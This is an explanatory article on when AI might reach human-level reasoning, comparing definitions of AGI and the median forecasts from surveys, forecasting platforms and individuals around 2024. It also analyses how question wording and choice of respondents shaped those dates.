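# When will AI reason at human level on most problems? The median forecasts of 2024 and the case for short timelines

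## What counts as human-level reasoning on most problems, and what does a median forecast say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. It has been a goal of AI researchers since their field began, but they have never agreed on how far off it is. A forecast of when it will arrive is called a timeline. Timelines were a specialist interest until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, which drew wider attention to them. By 2024, people often framed the question as when AI would reason as well as a human on most problems. Median forecasts from surveys, forecasting websites and individuals ranged from about 2027 to well past 2100.

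Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology. But the wording also leaves open whose reasoning sets the level (a typical adult's or that of someone with a doctorate) and which problems count (exam questions or paid work that takes weeks). No agreed test settles this. The Decoder, a news site about AI, noted in 2024 that AGI has no universally accepted definition. Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, concedes the same difficulty in the text of its question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. So anyone who wanted a date had to replace the loose question with one that defined its terms, and people chose very different definitions.

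### What the forecasters were looking at

Most of the short forecasts concerned language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Their makers can train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was still the usual reference point in early 2024. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before answering. Each step becomes part of the text the model works from next, so it can use the steps as scratch paper. In early 2024, users mostly got a chain of thought by asking for one.

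An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a command to the computer, then ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text for the next round. This software, called scaffolding, may also supply plans, checks and stored notes. People have episodic memory, which lets them recall particular past events. The models of early 2024 had no such memory beyond their context window, so developers used scaffolding to save notes to a file or database and retrieve the ones that looked relevant.

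Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI Timelines* records a written debate between three forecasters in 2023. Those with shorter timelines had in mind "agents built from LLMs, more or less", as Ajeya Cotra put it (an LLM is a large language model). In a later comment under *AI Timelines*, Cotra recalled that agents at the time were only starting to manage jobs that take a person a few minutes, such as looking something up on Wikipedia or writing a short program. By May 2026 the best agents had reached the level of tasks that take a person sixteen hours. METR, the organisation whose tests Cotra was referring to, wrote that month in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks no longer give reliable measurements above that level.

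### The yardsticks, from weakest to strongest

The order can only be rough, because several of these definitions, including the two from Metaculus, are strict in one respect and lax in another. Each Metaculus definition requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| | "Weakly general AI" | "First general AI system" |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
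| Language and knowledge | 90% or more on a robust set of Winograd schemas | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a broad question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Written problems | 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, counting one answer per problem |
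| Doing something | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* on less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, from human-readable instructions |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. In an adversarial test, the judges are told to ask hard questions and unmask the machine. A Winograd schema is a sentence in which it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big". According to Metaculus, a typical college-educated person could easily meet every condition in the left-hand column. The standard for the right-hand column is that at least some humans could meet each condition. That wording is from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies it from Metaculus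 for a parallel betting market.

Both questions also require a "unified" system, one that can, for instance, explain its own reasoning on an exam problem, so that a combination of four specialised programs doesn't qualify. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a developer could train one network on the SAT, Winograd schemas and the video game, and it would do all of them without being much good at anything else. Other conditions don't measure reasoning. One depends on whether the model's training data contained ten SAT exams, which its developer may not want to disclose. The stronger question can also resolve on a confident and credible statement from the developer, without a public demonstration.

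The stronger definition is both too strict and too lax, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It is too strict because it includes the model car task. Robotics lags behind, so a system could fail that task and still do office work or help with scientific research. It is too lax because none of its four conditions requires pursuing a goal over a long period or having a new scientific idea. The second problem seems more serious for anyone interested in reasoning.

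OpenAI's scale comes closest to the question as people asked it. The company showed employees a set of five levels on 9 July 2024, and the news agency Bloomberg reported them two days later, as PYMNTS recounts. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them:

1. Chatbots, which converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions (for several days on a user's behalf, in the fuller version).
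4. Innovators, which aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organisation.

OpenAI put itself on the first level and close to the second. In the fuller description of a Reasoner, which Quartz also gives, the problem-solving is "basic", and the person with a doctorate who serves as the standard has no access to tools. A physicist without a computer, a library or a colleague is much easier to match than a physicist at work. The scale doesn't label any point as AGI, so Goldman (2024) asked, in the headline of *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, where it was. The upper levels go beyond any one person's abilities, since nobody does the work of an organisation alone.

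In 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed replacing the single threshold with a sliding scale based on time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it does better at most kinds of mental work than most experts would if they had time t for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts, and the system may take more or less time. A 1-second AGI has to recognise objects and judge whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-hour AGI has to do problem sets, write short articles and handle most of the individual tasks in white-collar jobs. A 1-month AGI has to be able to supervise large projects, become proficient in a new field and make scientific discoveries. A 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer human projects nearly always break down into pieces of a year or less.

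Ngo thought task length mattered mainly because staying coherent over time is hard, even for people. Language models also get further from anything they saw in training the longer a task runs. In 2023 he judged that existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years short of 1-hour AGIs. METR's sixteen hours does not convert directly into his scale, because METR counts tasks that an agent completes half the time, drawn largely from software work, while Ngo requires a system to outperform most experts in most kinds of thinking.

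Cotra and colleagues chose as their yardstick the year in which AI systems could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Restricting it to remote jobs removes the model-car problem. The yardstick counts jobs that firms could automate, whether or not any firm has done so. It is still a high bar. One commenter under *AI Timelines* pointed out that 99% of remote jobs must include work at least as demanding as a software project that takes a skilled engineer a week. It might also be the wrong bar for some purposes, because a system that could learn any job as a new employee does, but had not yet learned most of them, would fail the test even though many people would consider it generally intelligent.

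AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used the most demanding definitions, and asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues about them. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility rather than adoption. Full automation of labor (FAOL) exists when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The researchers' combined median for FAOL came decades later than the one for HLMI, even though FAOL is hardly more demanding on paper, since an occupation is a set of tasks.

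Both definitions are far from the 2024 question, which was about reasoning as well as a person on "most problems". HLMI requires machines to do "every task" better than a person and at a lower cost. A machine that matched the best human thinkers but cost twice their salary would not count.

### One system, several verdicts

A system might answer a hard physics exam question in ten minutes, better than most people with a doctorate in the subject. Given a month of research in an unfamiliar field, the same system might start well but by the second week be repeating experiments that failed in the first. It would fit OpenAI's description of a Reasoner. It may well be a 1-hour AGI, and it could pass the question-answering and programming parts of Metaculus's stronger definition. But it would be nowhere near a 1-month AGI, it could not replace 99% of remote workers, and it would not be HLMI. Two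 forecasters could agree on every detail of this system, including the year it will appear, and still give dates for "human-level AI" decades apart because they define the term differently.

Conversely, a system that did every remote job in the economy but could not control a robot arm would fail Metaculus's stronger test, which requires assembling a model Ferrari.

Real systems have been similarly uneven. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes a 2025 test in which people talked for five minutes with another person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Yet leading models of that period still sometimes miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

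### Reading a median

A careful forecast gives, for each year $t$, the probability $F(t)$ that the system will exist by then. The 10% date, the median and the 90% date are the years in which $F$ reaches 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. AI Impacts asked half of the people who got its HLMI question for these three dates. The other half gave the probabilities that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years, which are also three points on such a curve.

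To fill in the rest, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a standard family of curves, usually lopsided, with a long tail to the right. An invented example shows what the lopsidedness does. Suppose that at the start of 2024 a forecaster's curve was

$$F(t) = 1 - \left(1 + \tfrac{t}{10}\right)e^{-t/10},$$

with $t$ in years from then. The 10% date falls in 2029, the median in 2040 and the 90% date in 2062. The likeliest time of arrival, where the curve climbs fastest, is around 2034, well before the median. Even there the chance for any single year is below 4%. So when this forecaster says "2040", she does not expect it to happen in 2040, and she would not be especially surprised by 2030 or by 2060.

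Actual forecasts are more spread out after the median than before it. In one snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with 1,499 forecasters, the median date was April 2030. The 25% date was October 2026, three and a half years earlier, and the 75% date was April 2038, eight years later. Forecasters gave a 1.7% probability to dates after 2199.

Suppose April 2030 comes, no such system exists, and the forecasters have learned nothing else in the meantime. Half of the original probability is gone, so the new median is the date that splits the remaining half in two. That is the old 75% date, April 2038. You can't tell from the median alone whether a forecaster whose date keeps slipping is making excuses or just updating correctly.

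A median also doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. One person may put nearly all their probability between 2038 and 2042 while another spreads it from 2027 to 2100, and both will report a median of 2040. The early part of the range often matters more for planning than the middle. A commenter under *AI Timelines* observed that AI safety work finished exactly at the median date would have an even chance of being too late. 80,000 Hours compares its groups of experts by the dates at which their forecasts reach 25%.

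AI Impacts averaged its respondents' curves and read the median off the average, which can produce a date that nobody in the group believed in. If half of a group were certain of arrival within ten years and the other half were certain it would take more than fifty, the average curve would stay at 50% from year ten to year fifty, and the "median" could be any date in between. The method also can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive, because a gamma curve always approaches 100%. For the HLMI question, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that scientific work continues without major negative disruption, so the resulting date leaves out any chance they gave to a war or another catastrophe stopping that work.

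## What dates did surveys, forecasting platforms and individuals give around 2024?

AI Impacts, the research project that wrote the definitions of HLMI and FAOL, collected by far the most answers. It surveyed AI researchers in 2022, in October 2023 and in December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the results for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 results came out only in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the medians.

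The other groups were smaller or less formal. Metaculus keeps a running median of its volunteers' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included 89 superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting political and economic events. Samotsvety is a team of successful forecasters who had followed AI more closely than most superforecasters. In 2024, 138 researchers answered a poll for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The polling company Public First put the question to British adults. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated a date from its Direct Approach model.

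The table converts forecasts given as a number of years from now into calendar years. Where people gave only probabilities or ranges, the last column shows what can be inferred from them. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Source | Date asked | People | Yardstick | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, from Grace and colleagues | June to August 2022 | 738 in all | HLMI | 2060 |
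| Same survey | June to August 2022 | 738 in all | FAOL | 2164 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 1,714 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Same survey | October 2023 | 774 | FAOL | 2116 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | December 2024 | 1,580 in all | HLMI | 2042 |
| Same survey | December 2024 | 1,580 in all | FAOL | 2098 |
| ICLR workshop poll | 2024 | 138 | AGI | Between 2029 and 2044 |
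| Metaculus | February 2024 | Open to anyone | AGI | 2031 |
| Metaculus, from 80,000 Hours | December 2024 | Over 1,000 | Four-part definition of AGI | 2031 |
| Samotsvety, from 80,000 Hours | 2023 | One team | Four-part definition of AGI | No median (28% by 2030) |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | 89 in all | Nick Bostrom believes AGI exists | Between 2050 and 2100 |
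| Public First | 2023 | 2,000 | AGI | 2030 to 2039 |
| Epoch's Direct Approach | 2023 | A model | Transformative AI | 2033 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 2022 | 1 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in Cotra and colleagues | November 2023 | 1 | 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| Ajeya Cotra, in Cotra and colleagues | November 2023 | 1 | 99% of remote jobs | 2036 |
| Ege Erdil, in Cotra and colleagues | November 2023 | 1 | 99% of remote jobs | 2063 |

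### AI researchers

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 took part. To keep the survey short, they gave each person only some of the questions, so far fewer people answered about HLMI or FAOL. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For FAOL, it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

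The HLMI median had come forward by 13 years since the summer of 2022, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. A change in who answered doesn't seem to explain the shift. Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from six venues, up from two, but those from the four new venues held similar opinions to the rest. They also ran Yuen's test, which compares two groups after setting aside the most extreme answers in each, on the respondents who had named a year for each of three given probabilities. The p-values were 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.0052 for FAOL, so random variation between the samples is also unlikely to explain the shift.

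The confidence band around the average HLMI forecast is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average, not because researchers agreed more. Their answers still ranged from the next few years to hundreds of years away, as 80,000 Hours points out.

Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less than the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a lab with ample resources could get an AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not any lab chose to. Respondents gave all but six at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year.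 Most of these tasks were already close, so their dates had less room to move. Still, it is odd that the forecast for HLMI, which covers all tasks together, moved so much more.

Some near-term forecasts went out of date quickly. In 2022 the researchers expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and in 2023 they brought that forward to 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could perhaps do it in 2023 and definitely could by 2024.

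Another question in the 2023 survey provides a check on its HLMI date of 2047. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years, or about 2042. That is fairly close to the HLMI date and much earlier than the FAOL date.

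The other result suggests a longer wait. 80,000 Hours reports that the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033 and a 10% chance by 2043. Yet the combined forecast for HLMI reaches 10% in 2027, even though HLMI would have to be able to do that job and every other. Averaging may explain some of this gap, because a small minority who expect HLMI very soon will raise the early part of an average curve but have little effect on the median respondent's answer.

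AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* later combined the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The paper recommends quoting that range rather than a median year. The combined forecast gives only about a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by the date people usually quote from the survey.

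For the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (about 10%). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Portfolio gives the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. The median for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 18 years earlier, to 2098, which is still 56 years after the HLMI median.

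Portfolio also notes that the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are due to the passage of time. The other 19 are due to forecasters moving the expected date earlier, mostly between 2022 and 2023.

*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also dates the release of these results to September 2026. The results were therefore about 21 months old when they appeared, so 2042 reflects what researchers thought in late 2024, not in 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the same page's figure of 2,778 respondents for 2023. According to Portfolio, the survey's authors think it probably under-represents researchers at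 the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

The ICLR poll is much smaller and cruder. Of the 138 researchers, 16.6% (about 23 people) thought AGI was five years away or less, and 37% (about 51) thought it was 20 or more years away, so the median answer was between five and 20 years. Each person gave a single guess, so the poll didn't measure how confident they were. Only one in six chose the shortest option, even though a workshop titled "How Far Are We From AGI" might be expected to attract people who thought AGI was near.

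### Forecasting platforms and superforecasters

In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 50 years away. The median was 2041 in February 2023 and 2031 a year later. It was 2031 again in December 2024, when 80,000 Hours recorded it along with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. Metaculus forecasters thus made their largest revisions before 2024, as the researchers had.

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected a much longer wait. One question asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligent AI, would believe that AGI exists. This avoids having to define AGI by leaving the decision to one well-informed person. The tournament also included specialists in AI and in existential risk, and these were the median probabilities at the end:

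| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 75% |
| AI specialists | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Existential-risk specialists | 10% | 48% | 90% |

None of the groups gave a date for 50%. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures crosses 50% at around 2077 for the superforecasters and in the first half of the 2050s for both groups of specialists. These dates are rough, since the real curves may not be straight.

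In a separate survey question, also from 2022, 33 superforecasters estimated when AI would meet Metaculus's four-part definition. Their median forecast reached 25% in either 2047 or 2048 (80,000 Hours reports both years). Either year is consistent with the superforecasters' 21% by 2050 on the Bostrom question, so that question's odd wording doesn't seem to explain their long timelines.

That is still about 20 years later than the date by which Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance, using what 80,000 Hours treats as the same definition. But the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and the Metaculus figure dates from two years after its release. In one of those years, the Metaculus median fell by ten years. The two groups' forecasts would probably have been closer if both had been asked on the same day.

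In 2023, Samotsvety gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, a considerably earlier forecast than the team's 2022 one. 80,000 Hours infers a 25% chance by about 2029. These figures don't determine a median, because a forecaster who gives 28% by 2030 might reach 50% in 2036 or in 2070, depending on what she expects to happen if the current approach to AI stalls.

In Public First's survey of 2,000 British adults, the median answer for the arrival of AGI was 2030 to 2039, close to the Metaculus forecast. Few of the respondents can have had a detailed view about AI research, so the agreement isn't much evidence for the date.

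### Individuals who gave their own forecasts

In November 2023, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question gave median estimates of how long it would be before AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Cotra and colleagues report four years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 years for Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and 40 years for Ege Erdil of Epoch. The three disagreed mainly about how much more computing power and engineering AI would need, and about how far to trust models that reduce the problem to computing power. Differences in wording or date cannot explain the tenfold range, because all three answered the same question at the same time.

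The debate's moderator guessed that most people would give a later date for the remote-jobs question than for "how long are your timelines?". If so, Kokotajlo's 2027 was even earlier relative to the AGI dates in the table than it looks, and Erdil's 2063 overstates how long he expected to wait for something many people would call AGI. The debate's graphs of all three forecasts carry a warning that they are very rough, especially at the early and late ends.

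In 2022, Cotra had put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, which left a 40% chance that it would take until after 2050. A year later, she gave a 50% chance by 2036 on the remote-jobs question. This suggests that her timeline had shortened, although the two questions differ, so it is hard to say by how much.

Epoch's Direct Approach, a calculation based on how models improve with more computing power, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and 50% by 2033. A date from such a model depends on its assumptions, and the builders often don't adopt it as their own forecast. Erdil, who worked at Epoch, had a median three decades later than the model's.

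Some of the shortest forecasts came from independent researchers and commentators online. In December 2024 Seth Herd, who had worked in computational neuroscience, expected AI that acts and learns on its own within five years. Nathan Helm-Burger had argued for several years that AGI would arrive in about 2027. Vladimir Nesov thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2029. If it had not arrived by then, he expected progress to slow because companies could no longer increase their spending so quickly, but he still thought AGI would probably arrive before 2040.

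None of the three explicitly named a year by which they saw a 50% chance. If "expected" and "concentrated" mean more likely than not, all three medians fall before 2030, close to Kokotajlo's. They were answering a request for arguments in favour of very short timelines, so their views don't represent those of people interested in AI in general.

Others in the same discussion went further. One described a scenario in which superintelligence would arrive between January and August 2026, but gave it only a 20% chance of coming true. Another argued that ChatGPT, released in 2022, was already AGI because it was artificial, general and intelligent.

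### Company heads and senior researchers

Some of the most quoted dates of the period came from prominent people in the industry, and hardly any of these dates were medians. When someone says AGI "could" arrive within five years, a listener can't tell whether they give it a 10% or a 90% chance.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, came closest to giving a median. In 2023 he suggested that human-level AI could arrive in two or three years, and said the odds might be "50-50". Taken at face value, this puts his median in 2025 or 2026. In October 2024 he published an essay about what he prefers to call "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across many fields and able to work independently. In *Here's how far we are from AGI*, a late 2024 round-up for Business Insider, Varanasi summarised Amodei's view as some form of AGI by 2026. Varanasi gave no probability,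 so 2026 might be Amodei's median or just the earliest date he thought realistic.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that AGI could arrive in four or five years. By late 2024, in Varanasi's paraphrase, he thought progress towards AGI would be especially clear towards the end of the decade, which doesn't commit him to AGI existing by then. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, expected in 2023 that AI would be "fairly competitive" with people within five years, a weaker claim than saying it would match them.

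Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, expected the industry to build "systems that can basically do anything a person can do remotely on a computer" within a few years. That ability is close to the remote-jobs yardstick, and "a few years" is close to Kokotajlo's four years.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote in 2023, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence". Varanasi quotes this but mentions only the early end of the range when introducing it, writing that Hinton thinks AI smarter than humans might come in as little as five years.

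In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, was 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in five to 20 years. He had earlier thought it would take decades or centuries. His median must lie between 2028 and 2043, because he put only 10% of his probability outside that range.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, said in March 2024 that he still expected human-level AI in 2029. He first gave that date in 1999, and he is one of the few people who did not change their forecast when ChatGPT came out.

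Richard Socher, who ran an AI search company, expected AI to automate 80% of jobs in three to five years, and was willing to call that AGI. He gave 10 to 200 years for a second definition, AI that learns as people do and matches some of the most logical people in vision, language and movement.

Varanasi reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought AI able to reason as well as people was at least a decade away. If that was his considered view in late 2024, his median was 2034 or later, well after Amodei's, even though both ran leading AI companies and had access to similar evidence. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, hoped to see AGI in his lifetime but wasn't sure he would.

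Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2024 that AGI "is not around the corner" and "will take years, if not decades", which could mean five years or 40. In March 2024 he added that AGI would not arrive as a single event but through "gradual progress". If he is right, people who watched the same systems improve could still disagree about the year in which AGI arrived.

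## How much of the disagreement came from the question and from who was asked?

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked randomly chosen groups of researchers different versions of the same question. The groups were alike on average, so a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the difference in the question. Few other forecasts allow this kind of check.

### From three numbers to a median

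Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher either the question about HLMI or the one about FAOL. They also randomly assigned the form of the answer. Some researchers gave years for three given probabilities (the "fixed-probabilities" version), while others gave probabilities for three given periods (the "fixed-years" version). The longest period was 50 years for FAOL but 40 for HLMI. This difference was a mistake in an earlier survey, and Grace and colleagues kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

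Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the survey for AI Impacts in 2024, gives the median answer to each question before any further processing:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
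| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

People who named years typically put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away. People who gave probabilities for the same definition typically saw only a 30% chance within 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap after fitting their curves, with an even chance in 17 years (2040) when people named years and 34 years (2057) when they gave probabilities. The familiar date of 2047 combines the two. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

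The gamma curve for each person's answers has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through any two of the three points but usually misses the third. Some misses were large. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, though, the combined forecast hardly changed.

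Grace and colleagues then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Averaging the dates would not have worked, because the researchers entered "never" as 100 million years, and a handful of such answers raised the average wait for a 50% chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years. Adamczewski preferred the median probability for each year, though he had very little confidence that this was an improvement. His method gives a similar 50% date but a more concentrated forecast than averaging the probabilities, which puts FAOL at 20% in 2051 and doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

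So for anyone who only wants the median, the statistics matter much less than the wording.

### Sixty-nine years between two similar questions

The choice between HLMI and FAOL had the largest effect. The median forecast was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, a gap of 69 years, although the definitions describe nearly the same machines. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the contrast "makes no sense". Taken literally, it would mean that machines outperform people at everything, including AI research, for two generations before anyone could automate the last job.

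The two questions were introduced differently. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Before answering the FAOL question, people gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Their most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate might well give a later date than someone asked about "every task" without that preparation, but Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap.

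Some respondents may also have overlooked the instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review written for decision-makers, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Since professional analysts read it that way, researchers filling in a 16-minute survey could have done the same. If they did, the 2116 date is partly a forecast of when firms and governments will let machines take over the work, which could be decades after machines are able to do it.

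One response is to give the medians very little weight, on the grounds that the respondents hadn't thought the matter through. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues accept that large framing effects are evidence against the forecasts' accuracy. The large sample doesn't help much either. Averaging thousands of guesses cancels out errors that point in different directions, but a question's wording pushes most people the same way.

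The researchers may understand what current systems lack and still be bad at predicting when those gaps will close, which is a separate skill.

The other response is that we can still use the combined answers to see which way opinion is moving and how widely it is spread. If a question's wording adds about the same bias each time, most of that bias disappears when we compare answers to the same question in different years. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it noted that the two questions got very different answers "as always", but that both forecasts had dropped sharply since 2022. The shift outweighed the effect of the answer format. In 2023, even the people who gave probabilities, the format that produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with a combined figure of 37 years in 2022.

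The surveys show a sharp shift towards earlier dates between 2022 and 2023, but not a steady trend in that direction since 2016. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI median barely moved and the FAOL median moved later by 26 years. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2025 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2023 one. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had forecast in 2016, 15 had later dates by 2023.

Adamczewski's reanalysis shows the spread of opinion better than the original medians do. His combined forecast, which gives the two questions equal weight, reaches a 50% chance of full automation in 2073. The middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. On FAOL alone, respondents' probabilities for 2080 and 2100 fell into two big clusters, one near zero and one near certainty, so the median could shift by decades if a few people moved from one cluster to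 the other.

Thezvi recommends treating 2047, the date for HLMI, as what researchers really think and using 2116 only for comparison with other years' surveys. That may be right, since "every task" is the simpler idea, but the answers don't show that people considered HLMI more carefully, and it's easy to prefer whichever date already seems more plausible. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both, so readers of that literature will mostly have seen the earlier date without learning of the later one.

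The gap between researchers and other forecasters also depends on which question the researchers were asked. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2043 for Samotsvety, which is four years before the researchers' HLMI date and 73 years before their FAOL date.

### Who answers, and what they have at stake

The 2023 survey went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 15% of recipients answered at least one question. AI Impacts offered everyone $50, based on the results of a small trial with and without payment. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions would be less likely to affect whether they took part.

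Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list. These differences probably didn't distort the dates much, because neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI.

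People with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They made up about two in five of those whose place of study was known. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, so correcting for this would make the median forecast roughly a year earlier.

These checks can't detect a bias in attitudes that don't show up in a CV. For example, researchers who find talk of human-level AI silly may delete the email. But only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about the timing, so enthusiasts evidently didn't dominate the survey. That low figure makes the sample look fairly representative, though it also makes the answers look unconsidered.

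Forum users have often thought about timelines for years, but they chose to do so, and someone who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to join the discussion. When forum users give early dates, it is therefore hard to tell whether studying the subject led them to those dates or whether people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to study it. The survey by Grace and colleagues has a similar ambiguity on another question. Of the respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the subject may have made people more worried, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

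Forecasting platforms and tournaments can reward people for being right. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of the 2022 tournament, points out that the tournament's participants had this incentive and may have spent more time on their answers than people in earlier exercises. But there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill carries over from short-range questions to technical subjects or to events decades away. It's also difficult to reward anyone for a good forecast about 2100.

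Specialists in forecasting AI and superforecasters disagree even when they answer the same question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a pilot study asked both groups how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters.

Some questions are only indirectly about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts on one of its panels to predict what the other panelists would say about AI progress in 2030. The average expert expected 23% of them to choose a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of the scenario itself and corrected it after criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

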